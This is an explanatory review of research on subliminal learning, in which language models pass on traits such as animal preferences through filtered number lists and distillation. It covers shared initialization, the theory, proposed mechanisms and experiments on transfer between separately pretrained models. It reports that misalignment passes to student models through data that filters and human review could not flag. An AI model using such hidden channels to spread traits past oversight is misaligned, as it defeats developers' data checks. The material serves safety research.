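# Which real training pipelines meet the shared-initialization condition for hidden trait transmission

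## What is hidden trait transmission, and when do two models share an initialization?

Hidden trait transmission is the passing of a behavioural trait from one language model to another through training data unrelated to the trait. In the standard example, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model that is fond of owls becomes fond of owls too. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name most researchers use, subliminal learning, and reported that the effect occurred only when both models had the same starting point.

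Developers routinely train models on other models' outputs, so it matters which of their methods meet the shared-initialization condition. That depends on what counts as a starting point, and explaining this requires some background on how developers build language models.

### From random numbers to an assistant

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers called weights. For a given piece of text, the weights determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

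The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering requests. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, therefore had to replace questions about favourite animals with unfinished sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it (trains it further, on a much smaller set of data) on example answers, then often on pairs of better and worse answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at a task. Many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes it as the stage for teaching domain knowledge, such as code or medical databases.

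The developer can save the weights at any point during training. A saved set is called a checkpoint, and the developer can later start several different training runs from it.

Pretraining took much longer than post-training for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the larger model, with 32 billion weights, went through 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, then two short stages of roughly 100 billion tokens each, one for skills like mathematics and one for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 high-end processors. Post-training took about nine more days, including repeated runs with different settings. This difference gives a developer a strong reason to pretrain once and derive several models from the result.

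### Three kinds of supervision from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest form, hard-label distillation, the developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's written answers, just as if people had written them. The developer needs nothing else from the teacher.

Logit distillation uses more of the teacher. At each position in a text the teacher assigns a probability *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) to every token *v* in its vocabulary, and the student assigns its own, *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*). Training then reduces the mismatch between them, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

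Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) · log [ *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) ]

This sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that at some point in a list of numbers, the teacher gives 384 a 4% probability of coming next and the student gives it 2%. A student trained on text learns at most that 384 came up this time, whereas one trained on probabilities receives the 4% and the teacher's probability for every other token.

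With enough examples, though, both methods pull the student toward the same target because, as Thinking Machines point out, sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. A large set of number lists therefore also contains information about the probabilities that produced them, although each list contains only a little.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) classifies the previous two methods as off-policy because the student trains on text that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines use the score log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>S</sub> for the token the student chose. If the student in the example above writes 384, the score is log(0.04/0.02), about +0.69, and training makes 384 a little more likely. Thinking Machines compare off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster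 play superbly in positions a novice will rarely reach, ordinary reinforcement learning to playing alone and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to playing with a coach who grades every move.

Hidden transmission can occur in this arrangement even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Tang and colleagues removed from training every student-written text that named an animal, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference for its favourite animal. At every position in the remaining text, the teacher's probabilities still included one for that animal's name.

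### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used the simplest method, text. They started with one model and made it a teacher by adding a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, which told it to love owls. A version in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."

The teacher then generated numbers. A typical prompt showed it a few random numbers and asked for more, with nothing else in the reply. A typical answer began "285, 574, 384".

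A filter then discards any reply that departs from a strict format. In the close reconstruction in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), a reply passes only if it consists of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with the same separator throughout. This rule excludes words, but the numbers could in principle contain a code. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a second model to check lists from a cat-loving teacher and flag anything with a conceivable link to cats. The instructions for that check mention the number 9, for a cat's nine lives, and the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in the standard computer code for letters.

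The student was a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the surviving lists and then asked it about its favourite animal in many wordings, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." A "preference" here means how often the answer is an owl.

The experiment has two controls. The first is the original model before any fine-tuning, which shows how often it names owls anyway. The second is a student trained on numbers from the original model with no owl instruction, which shows whether fine-tuning on any list of numbers changes a model's answers about animals. Students of teachers instructed to love owls named owls substantially more often than either control, and the result held for other animals and for trees.

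The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the animal. In Amjith and colleagues' replication on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the original model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of answers, and the students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%. In the same project, students of owl-loving teachers named owls in only 9%. Hadley and Gultepe got nearly 100% for some animals with Meta's Llama 3.1. Blank and colleagues tried sixteen animals on another Qwen model, and preferences for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer at all.

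What the student picks up is also less clear than the owl story suggests. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to *hate* cats, and those students named cats as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of teachers that loved cats. Sentiment did matter for the colour crimson, with rates of 65% for students of a teacher that loved it and 3% for students of one that hated it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one trait changed the probability of thirty related ones. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald", and in 678 of 900 cases some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. So the student sometimes acquires a topic or a related trait rather than the teacher's exact trait.

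The effect is worrying because it extends beyond animal preferences to harmful traits. Cloud and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with a misaligned teacher, meaning one with harmful tendencies its developers did not want, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. The student still became misaligned. The same happened when the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. They also looked for the hidden traits in the data, using other language models as detectors and reading many examples themselves, but could not reliably find them.

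### What the two models have to share

Training on numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues supported this result with a theorem about a single small training step from shared starting weights. But later tests, including those of Tang and colleagues, found some transfer between separately pretrained models, usually weaker when the data were number lists.

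Cloud and colleagues phrase the condition as sharing "the same base model". They mean whatever model both copies started from, and in the replications that is usually a finished chat model. Blank and colleagues, for instance, began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Two chat models with different post-training can still have the same base model underneath, in the strict sense of the model that came out of pretraining. That looser kinship is the one that matters for most real pipelines, and it is easy to confuse with several others. The Olmo 3 models make a convenient family tree:

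```
Olmo 3 Base 7B
 ├─ Olmo 3 Think 7B
 ├─ Olmo 3 Instruct 7B
 └─ Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B

Olmo 3 Base 32B
 ├─ Olmo 3 Think 32B
 │   └─ Olmo 3.1 Think 32B
 └─ Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B
```

"7B" and "32B" mean that a model has 7 billion or 32 billion weights. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. OLMo 2, in the last row of the table below, is the previous generation.

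| Pair | Pretrained checkpoint | Pretraining data | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B and Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | same | same | same |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | same | same | same |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B and Olmo 3 Think 32B | different | same mix | same |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B and OLMo 2 Instruct 7B | different | different | same |

Only the first two pairs share an initialization. The 7B and 32B models have the same family name and were trained on the same mix of documents, but each was pretrained separately. They could hardly have started from the same set of weights, since models of different sizes have weights of different shapes.

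A shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, is the weakest clue that two models share an initialization, because a developer can adopt a tokenizer without adopting any weights. Olmo 3 took its tokenizer from OLMo 2, which had derived it from one of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Olmo's weights came from GPT-4. A shared tokenizer does affect which kinds of distillation are convenient, because a student can match a teacher's probabilities only where a token means the same thing in both models. For some pairs of models, Tang and colleagues had to cut both vocabularies down to the part they had in common.

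"Initialization" literally refers to the random seed, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator. Two models with the same shape and seed can begin pretraining with identical random weights, though they may end it with different ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes a collection made for studying the effects of seeds, consisting of small Pythia research models at five sizes, with ten seeds for each size. Three of the models were supposed to start from different random weights than the original Pythia-160M, but Tang and colleagues inspected the files and found that all three had switched to exact copies of the original's weights at the very start of training. They were also trained on the same data in the same order. The only difference was that the program that updates the weights still held a leftover from the first calculation.

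Models trained with the same seed, and with nearly everything else about the run matched, still ended pretraining about as far from the original model as models trained on the data in a different order. Traits passed between these near-duplicates and the original much less well than from the original to a copy of itself. Sharing a seed is therefore not a substitute for sharing a pretrained checkpoint.

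In industry, the question is therefore nearly always whether two models started from the same pretrained checkpoint. Hardly anyone pretrains the same model twice from one seed, but developers routinely start several models from one checkpoint, which is sensible given the cost of pretraining. Product names are a poor guide to which models share a checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, despite their different names and release dates, and suggest that both were likely trained from the same checkpoint.

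Two models that share an initialization can still differ in how far their weights have diverged since. The owl teacher was created with a system prompt, which changes no weights, so the teacher and the untrained student were the same model with and without an instruction. Blank and colleagues also tried a teacher whose weights had changed slightly, after fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers. A teacher in a commercial pipeline may have had far more training than that. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B shares a base with its predecessor, but Ettinger and colleagues gave it another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors.

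## Why does a shared starting point let a trait pass through unrelated data?

A network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training a teacher to favor owls also slightly changes the number lists it produces. A student trained to imitate those lists has to change its weights too. If it started from the teacher's original weights, its changes tend to resemble the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step, and the argument takes only a few lines if mismatch is measured by squared error.

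### The argument for one small step

Call the shared starting weights θ<sub>0</sub>. Training on the trait moved the teacher to θ<sub>0</sub> + Δ, where Δ is a list of small changes, one for each weight. The student is still at θ<sub>0</sub>. Write *f*(θ) for a model's outputs on some unrelated input. The student's loss is then

½ ‖*f*(θ) − *f*(θ<sub>0</sub> + Δ)‖²

Let J be the table of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, taken at θ<sub>0</sub>. Each entry gives the change in one output per unit change in one weight, so for small Δ the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A step of gradient descent with step size α moves the student by about

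αJᵀJΔ

This step points in broadly the same direction as the teacher's change, Δ, if their inner product is positive. To compute the inner product, we multiply the matching entries of the two changes and add the results.

Δ · αJᵀJΔ = α‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative. It is zero only when JΔ is zero, which means the trait had no first-order effect on the unrelated outputs and left nothing to imitate. The derivation makes no assumption about the inputs, which can be number lists, computer code or random noise.

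Moving toward the teacher's weights isn't quite the same as acquiring the trait. But suppose Δ was itself a gradient step on the teacher's own training loss L<sub>T</sub>, so that Δ = −ε∇L<sub>T</sub> for some small ε. The student's step then changes that loss by about

∇L<sub>T</sub> · αJᵀJΔ = −(α/ε)‖JΔ‖²

which is zero or less. The student gets slightly better at whatever the teacher trained on, without a single example of it.

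A network with two weights, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, illustrates the effect. Both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. The unrelated output is θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>, and the trait output is θ<sub>1</sub>. Training changed the teacher's weights by Δ = (1,0), which raised both outputs from 0 to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's unrelated output. The gradient of that output is J = (1,1), so JΔ = 1, and with α = 0.1 the student's weights move by 0.1 × (1,1) = (0.1, 0.1). This raises the student's trait output by 0.1.

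If training continues until the student's unrelated output reaches 1, the student stops at (0.5, 0.5), with half of the teacher's trait. One unrelated output isn't enough to determine which of the two weights the teacher changed. If the student also trained on a second one, such as θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>, it would end at (1, 0).

Suppose the student's trait output is instead (−1,0)·θ, as it might be in a network with different initial weights. The unrelated output is the same as before, so the student takes the same step of (0.1, 0.1) and imitates the teacher just as well, but its trait output falls by 0.1. Real networks can differ in this way because the effect of one weight depends on the others. For example, raising a weight that feeds a neuron raises the final output if the neuron's outgoing connection is positive and lowers it if the connection is negative. Two networks with different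 random weights will agree on the direction of some weights' effects and disagree on others, and there is no reason to expect the agreements to outweigh the disagreements.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only one small step from θ<sub>0</sub>, while a real student takes thousands. A shared start guarantees that this step never moves the student away from the teacher, but the theorem doesn't rule out a similar pull toward the teacher when the two models start from different weights. It also doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect, because α‖JΔ‖² could be very small.

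The theorem leaves two further gaps for language models. Developers usually train them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, and this rescaling can make the inner product with Δ negative. The owl teacher is harder to explain because its trait comes from a system prompt, which changes no weights. Δ is therefore zero and the theorem doesn't apply, yet the trait still passes.

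Several groups have tested how far the theorem applies using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. A small network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on digit images, and its loss depends only on the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It can then classify digits, although it never trained on images of them.

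*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracked this process in 100 runs with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. At each step, the researchers compared the direction that improved the imitation with the direction that would have improved digit classification. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only barely. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

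Kitkana and Arora tested whether so slight an agreement could be responsible by removing from each training step only the part that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs as closely as before. The researchers also tried a penalty that kept the students' extra outputs close to their original values early in training. This mostly delayed the effect, and accuracy still reached 49%.

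Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a weak push adds up in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They split each of the student's updates into a part that keeps the never-negative form of the one-step result and a remainder, which comes from the drift of the derivatives during training and from the teacher's other training examples. They assume that the remainder averages out to zero, so only the never-negative part accumulates. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption. The push toward the digit task was noisy but persistently positive with a shared start, and close to zero without one. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

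The size of the effect was also predictable, at least in this setting. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, calculated the student's first step before any training and took its cosine with Δ. Across 54 kinds of noise image, this cosine ranked the conditions by the students' eventual accuracy almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95). For fine-grained noise, the calculation predicted 81.5% accuracy and the students reached 82.5%, presumably because telling digits apart depends on edges. Madl had expected this noise to transfer little, because digits are smooth shapes. When teacher and student had different random starts, the cosine was zero or negative, and the students stayed at chance.

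In the MNIST experiments above, where a shared start looked indispensable, students with a different start differed from the teacher in every layer. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, gave the student new random hidden layers and kept only its output layers the same as the teacher's. Transfer weakened, but it recovered when the network had enough extra outputs. It even worked when the student was a convolutional network, a different architecture from the teacher's. Their explanation is that each extra output is a fixed summary of the last hidden layer. A student that matches many such summaries has to reproduce the teacher's hidden layer, which the digit outputs can then use. When the layer for the digit outputs was also new and random, accuracy stayed at chance.

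Brockers and colleagues also found that transfer can fail when teacher and student share every starting weight. It collapsed when the last hidden layer was very wide, mainly because the student's extra-output layer drifted during training. In this small network, a shared start is therefore neither necessary nor always enough. These results do not establish that unrelated models are at equal risk, because the students still shared the output layers with their teacher. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the layer that turns internal activity into token probabilities, which Brockers and colleagues leave to future work to test.

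### How the signal gets through in language models

Language models use the same vocabulary for numbers and for owls, with no separate set of meaningless outputs. The student usually trains on sampled text, and the teacher may differ from the student only in its prompt. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how traits pass between models in this setting, and these accounts partly explain different things.

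*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the data carry the trait. At most points in a number list, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next token. At a few points the choice is close enough for the teacher's bias to change it, so that one teacher writes 384 where the other would write 385. Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens. Excluding them from the student's training loss removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer of the student was enough for the trait to pass, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

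This finding locates the signal but doesn't explain why a preference for 384 should turn into a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues propose an explanation based on steering vectors. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues computed the average shift that the instruction to love cats causes in the teacher's activations, and argue that the student learns to reproduce this shift.

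Their best evidence comes from interventions. Adding the vector to a model with no cat prompt made it produce number lists that gave students a preference for cats. Removing the vector from a teacher that had the prompt eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the trained student's shift along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helps predict the numbers. Adding it to the original model reduced prediction error on the cat teacher's lists by about a third as much as supplying the cat prompt did. A student trained to predict those lists can therefore do better by acquiring something like the vector, which also gives it a preference for cats.

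The account also explains some of the failures. Adding the vector directly did not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those four preferences transferred. Peacocks fit the account less well, because the vector did produce that preference but students acquired it only after ten passes through the data instead of the usual two. The shared start matters because a steering vector has both effects that follow from its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and accidental effects on things like digits. Filtering removes the meaningful effects from the data and leaves the accidental ones. Those depend on the particular model, so they don't pass the trait to a different model.

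Hadley and Gultepe attribute transmission mainly to accidental structure in the network. They treat the teacher as nearly a random network when it writes numbers, so a prompt about owls slightly changes the distribution of numbers in an arbitrary way. A student can link the numbers back to owls only if it contains the same arbitrary connections. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, the noise should have obscured them. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait, but Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it is less certain whether it is the main carrier in an ordinary model.

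The two groups disagree about prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe found the steering vector in students only when they had used a steering vector to create the teacher. With a prompted teacher, the students' activations showed little trace of it, and a steering vector trained directly on the teacher's numbers did not reliably produce the preference. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe trained their vector at one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues, in their Qwen experiments, added the student's vector at every layer. The two groups also computed their vectors from different prompts and mostly worked with different models. Blank and colleagues' interventions are strong evidence that a single direction accounts for much of the transmission in the models they tested, but they don't claim that it accounts for all of it. It also doesn't explain transmission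 in MNIST, where a student they allowed to learn only fixed shifts of this kind stayed near chance accuracy.

### Does the training method matter more than the starting point?

For part of 2026, it seemed that hidden transmission might be specific to one training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent. The latter result is odd because the theorem describes plain gradient descent.

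Later results overturned the stronger claim. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used teachers with a steering vector and got transfer under full fine-tuning, and also under plain gradient descent after enough searching for good settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. Full fine-tuning could still pass on the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data, and repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect as adding new examples.

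Feng and colleagues suspect that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that "behave like a cat lover" is a simpler way to fit the lists than many separate adjustments to digits. That would be consistent with the steering-vector account. It also means that a small experiment in which full fine-tuning produces no visible transfer is weak evidence about what happens when a developer fully fine-tunes on millions of examples.

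Nief and colleagues' finding that the trait was largely tied to the text around the training data has held up better. They trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt, and at rank 32 it mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without a system prompt. Even if a student starts with exactly the same weights as its teacher, it may show little of the trait when people use it in a different context.

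### What should happen when two models share only part of their history?

The algebra above extends to a teacher and student that share a pretrained checkpoint but have had different post-training. Suppose the teacher acquires a trait through a further small weight change τ. Compare two copies of the student, one trained on this teacher's outputs and one on outputs from the same teacher before it had the trait. Differences in post-training affect both copies alike and drop out of the comparison. The remaining difference between their first steps has an inner product with τ of about

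α (J<sub>S</sub>τ) · (J<sub>T</sub>τ)

where J<sub>S</sub> and J<sub>T</sub> hold the derivatives at the student's and the teacher's weights. If the weights are the same, this is the squared length from before. If they differ, the sign depends on whether the change τ would shift the unrelated outputs in similar ways in both models. That is plausible for two models a short fine-tuning run away from a common checkpoint, and becomes less so as their training diverges. The student must also still respond to τ by showing the trait, which the two-weight example shows is not a given. On this reasoning, different post-training should weaken transmission gradually and not switch it off.

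The explanations proposed for language models lead to similar expectations for different reasons. If divergence tokens carry the signal, transmission depends on whether the two models have nearly tied next-token probabilities at the same points and whether the trait shifts them the same way. Post-training that changes a model's probabilities would move some of those points and leave others in place. If a steering vector carries the signal, its accidental effects on numbers have to persist in both models.

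Blank and colleagues checked this last condition on Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Olmo 3 Think 7B, which share a base. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured whether this improved its predictions of number lists that the other model had written with the same trait. It did in both directions, though by less than for the model's own lists. Steering an Olmo model made its predictions of Qwen's lists worse. The comparison shows that the signal needed for transmission survives different post-training, but it doesn't show how much of a trait would pass, because no student was trained.

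The random-network account makes the sharpest prediction about models with no common checkpoint. If the connections between owls and numbers are purely accidental, two separately pretrained models should share none of them, and no trait should pass between them. Hadley and Gultepe allow for an exception if training on similar data produces some of the same structure in both models. That exception may be necessary, because Tang and colleagues found that traits pass between Pythia models with different initial weights.

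Madl's experiments with language models point to one such common structure. He trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven", and removed that word from the student's training target. The student's probability of producing "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of words like "eight" and "nine", and a model's output layer ties similar words together. Separately trained models tend to arrange their vocabularies alike, so this route shouldn't require a common checkpoint. It is also easier to explain, because "eight" and "seven" are related. When Madl repeated the test with number lists and a favourite digit, the same mechanism raised the digit's probability to only about 2%.

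## Is a shared starting point necessary?

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues shows that a shared starting point is enough to pull a student toward its teacher in one small training step, but not that one is necessary, which only experiments can settle. Until autumn 2026, nearly all the experiments with number lists suggested that it was necessary. In October, Tang and colleagues reported that traits passed between separately pretrained models under every condition they tested. The effect was usually much smaller than between copies of one model when students trained on text, but often not much smaller when they trained on the teacher's probabilities.

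### Tests between separately pretrained chat models

Cloud and colleagues trained students on number lists generated by teachers based on different models. Traits did not transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, and most pairs of different GPT models showed no reliable increase in the teacher's trait. Traits did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which supports the need for a shared starting point if OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

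"Subliminal Learning" treats the failures as evidence that the signal depends on the particular model. If the lists had contained a code for "owl" that any capable model could work out, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. But the tests were small, with as few as five runs for some pairs of models and a different animal in each run. Tests that small can detect a gain of tens of percentage points but could easily miss a gain of one or two.

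Blank and colleagues ran a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, using each model as both teacher and student. Each student trained on the other model's filtered number lists and then gave 5,000 answers about its favourite animal. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's favourite.

| Teacher's animal | Qwen student of an Olmo teacher | Untrained Qwen | Olmo student of a Qwen teacher | Untrained Olmo |
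|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Dog | 5.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Tiger | 2.6% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 11.3% |

Four of the six rates fell and the other two rose by 0.2 and 1.3 points, so Blank and colleagues concluded that no transfer had occurred. The falls suggest that training on number lists by itself changes answers about animals. Such a drop could hide a small gain from the teacher's preference, because the comparison is with the untrained model. A student trained on neutral lists would have been a better comparison.

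The result was similar within one model family. A teacher that favored cats, based on the 7B version of Qwen2.5, raised the rate of cat answers from 2.0% to 67.7% in students based on the same model. In students based on the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 14B versions, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

By August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe treated the need for a shared starting point as an established fact for their theory to explain. But there were already a few exceptions. Schrodi and colleagues had reported modest transfer through number lists between Gemma and Qwen models, though they left a systematic study to others.

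### How Tang and colleagues separated the possible causes

Qwen and Olmo differ in their random starting weights, training data, size and architecture, so if transfer between them fails, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Tang and colleagues used small research models that let them change these one or two at a time. Their main model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights. They compared it with versions that had different random starting weights, saw the training documents in a different order, or both. They pretrained several of these versions themselves. They also used OLMo models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on three different collections of text.

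In these experiments, "same initialization" means that two models had the same random weights before pretraining. Only the pairs labelled "same model" share a pretrained checkpoint, as a teacher and student in a commercial pipeline might.

The researchers made a teacher by fine-tuning a base model to complete 50 sentence openings about favourite animals with one particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. After filtering the results, the researchers trained a student on 10,000 of them. They measured the average probability that the student would complete 50 new openings with the teacher's animal. They also trained control students, with the same settings, on lists from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

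The amount of transfer depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and many combinations of settings produced none. An average over all combinations could hide transfer that occurred in only a few, so Tang and colleagues counted "exceedances." An exceedance is a student that gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than *every* control student does for the same pair of models and the same animal, whatever settings the controls used.

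For example, ten teachers and 30 student settings produce 300 students and 30 controls. If the teacher's preference made no difference, roughly one student in 31 would beat all 30 controls by luck. To estimate the chance level more exactly, the researchers randomly reassigned the "control" label among runs with the same settings, recounted the students that beat every control, and repeated this 20,000 times. The chance level in the table below is the 95th percentile of those counts. The table gives gains only for students that beat every control, in percentage points relative to each student's own control.

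| Teacher and student | Exceedances (share of students) | Chance level | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | |
| Same model | 5,806 (97%) | 258 | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 5,730 (47%) | 383 | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 957 (16%) | 264 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initialization and data order | 5,010 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 | 61.1 |
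| **OLMo** | | | | |
| Same model | 907 (86%) | 62 | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 785 (37%) | 101 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialization, same corpus | 501 (48%) | 61 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different initialization and corpus | 767 (37%) | 101 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and architectures** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 1,703 (18%) | 401 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 774 (14%) | 229 | 2.5 | 18.9 |

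Every count is well above its chance level, so some transfer occurred in all ten conditions. This is good evidence that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared pretrained checkpoint, random initialization, data order, corpus, model size or architecture.

However, the gains were much smaller without a shared checkpoint. In Pythia, the median gain was 35.3 points for copies of the same model and 0.8 points when both initialization and data order differed. These medians understate the gap because they include only exceedances, which made up 97% of students in the first case and 19% in the second.

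The 0.8 figure also pools four animals with quite different results. The median gain was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs. Before fine-tuning, the Pythia-160M models gave the animals in the study probabilities between about 0.1% and 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points can double an animal's probability and still leave it very low.

Sharing the random start increased transfer in Pythia. For dogs, transfer averaged over all students, not just the exceedances, was 6.8 points higher than when models shared neither the start nor the data order. Sharing only the data order gave no clear advantage. But models with the same random start and a different data order still transferred far less than copies of one pretrained model, so most of the effect in the original experiments must come from what the models share after pretraining.

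Tang and colleagues also pretrained Pythia-160M again with the original seed and data order, but on different hardware. Small numerical differences can accumulate over a long training run. Transfer between this model and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained with different data orders.

In OLMo, sharing a corpus led to at least as much transfer as sharing a random start, with median gains of 3.4 and 2.1 points. The differences among the three conditions without a shared checkpoint were not statistically significant, and all three averaged 8 to 9 points less transfer than copies of the same model. These experiments used only one animal, the elephant, so they are not a reliable basis for ranking corpus against initialization. Three of the 15 pairs of different OLMo models showed no significant transfer, and the teacher in all three was the model pretrained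 on the Dolma 1.7 corpus.

The gains don't seem to reflect a general increase in talk about animals. In the two cross-model cases large enough to check, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points, while no other animal gained more than 0.1. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between different models, though not every preference did in every condition.

### When the student learns from probabilities

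Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with on-policy distillation. They gave the teachers a preference by training them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing that people love bears. The documents imitated encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and forum posts. The student then continued the openings of ordinary documents, and at each position the teacher supplied its probability for every token in the vocabulary. Control students learned from teachers trained on similar documents that mentioned no animals.

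The researchers had a larger language model check the text that passed the animal-word filter for even subtle references to the target animal. It flagged 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls', so very little of the preference was visible in the text.

Among ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student assigned the teacher's animal a higher probability after training than its control did. Teacher-student pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs with different starting weights, data orders or both.

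The result mostly held across model sizes and families. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, a 1-billion-weight OLMo model from AMD, and small Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. The bear preference passed from teacher to student in 26 pairs. In the other four, the teacher had at least 1 billion weights and the student was Pythia-160M.

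In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student acquired more of the preference for bears from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. The difference was about 30 points when AMD's OLMo taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. Stronger preferences in the teachers don't fully explain this, because in five of the 13 pairs the teacher built on a different model had the weaker preference.

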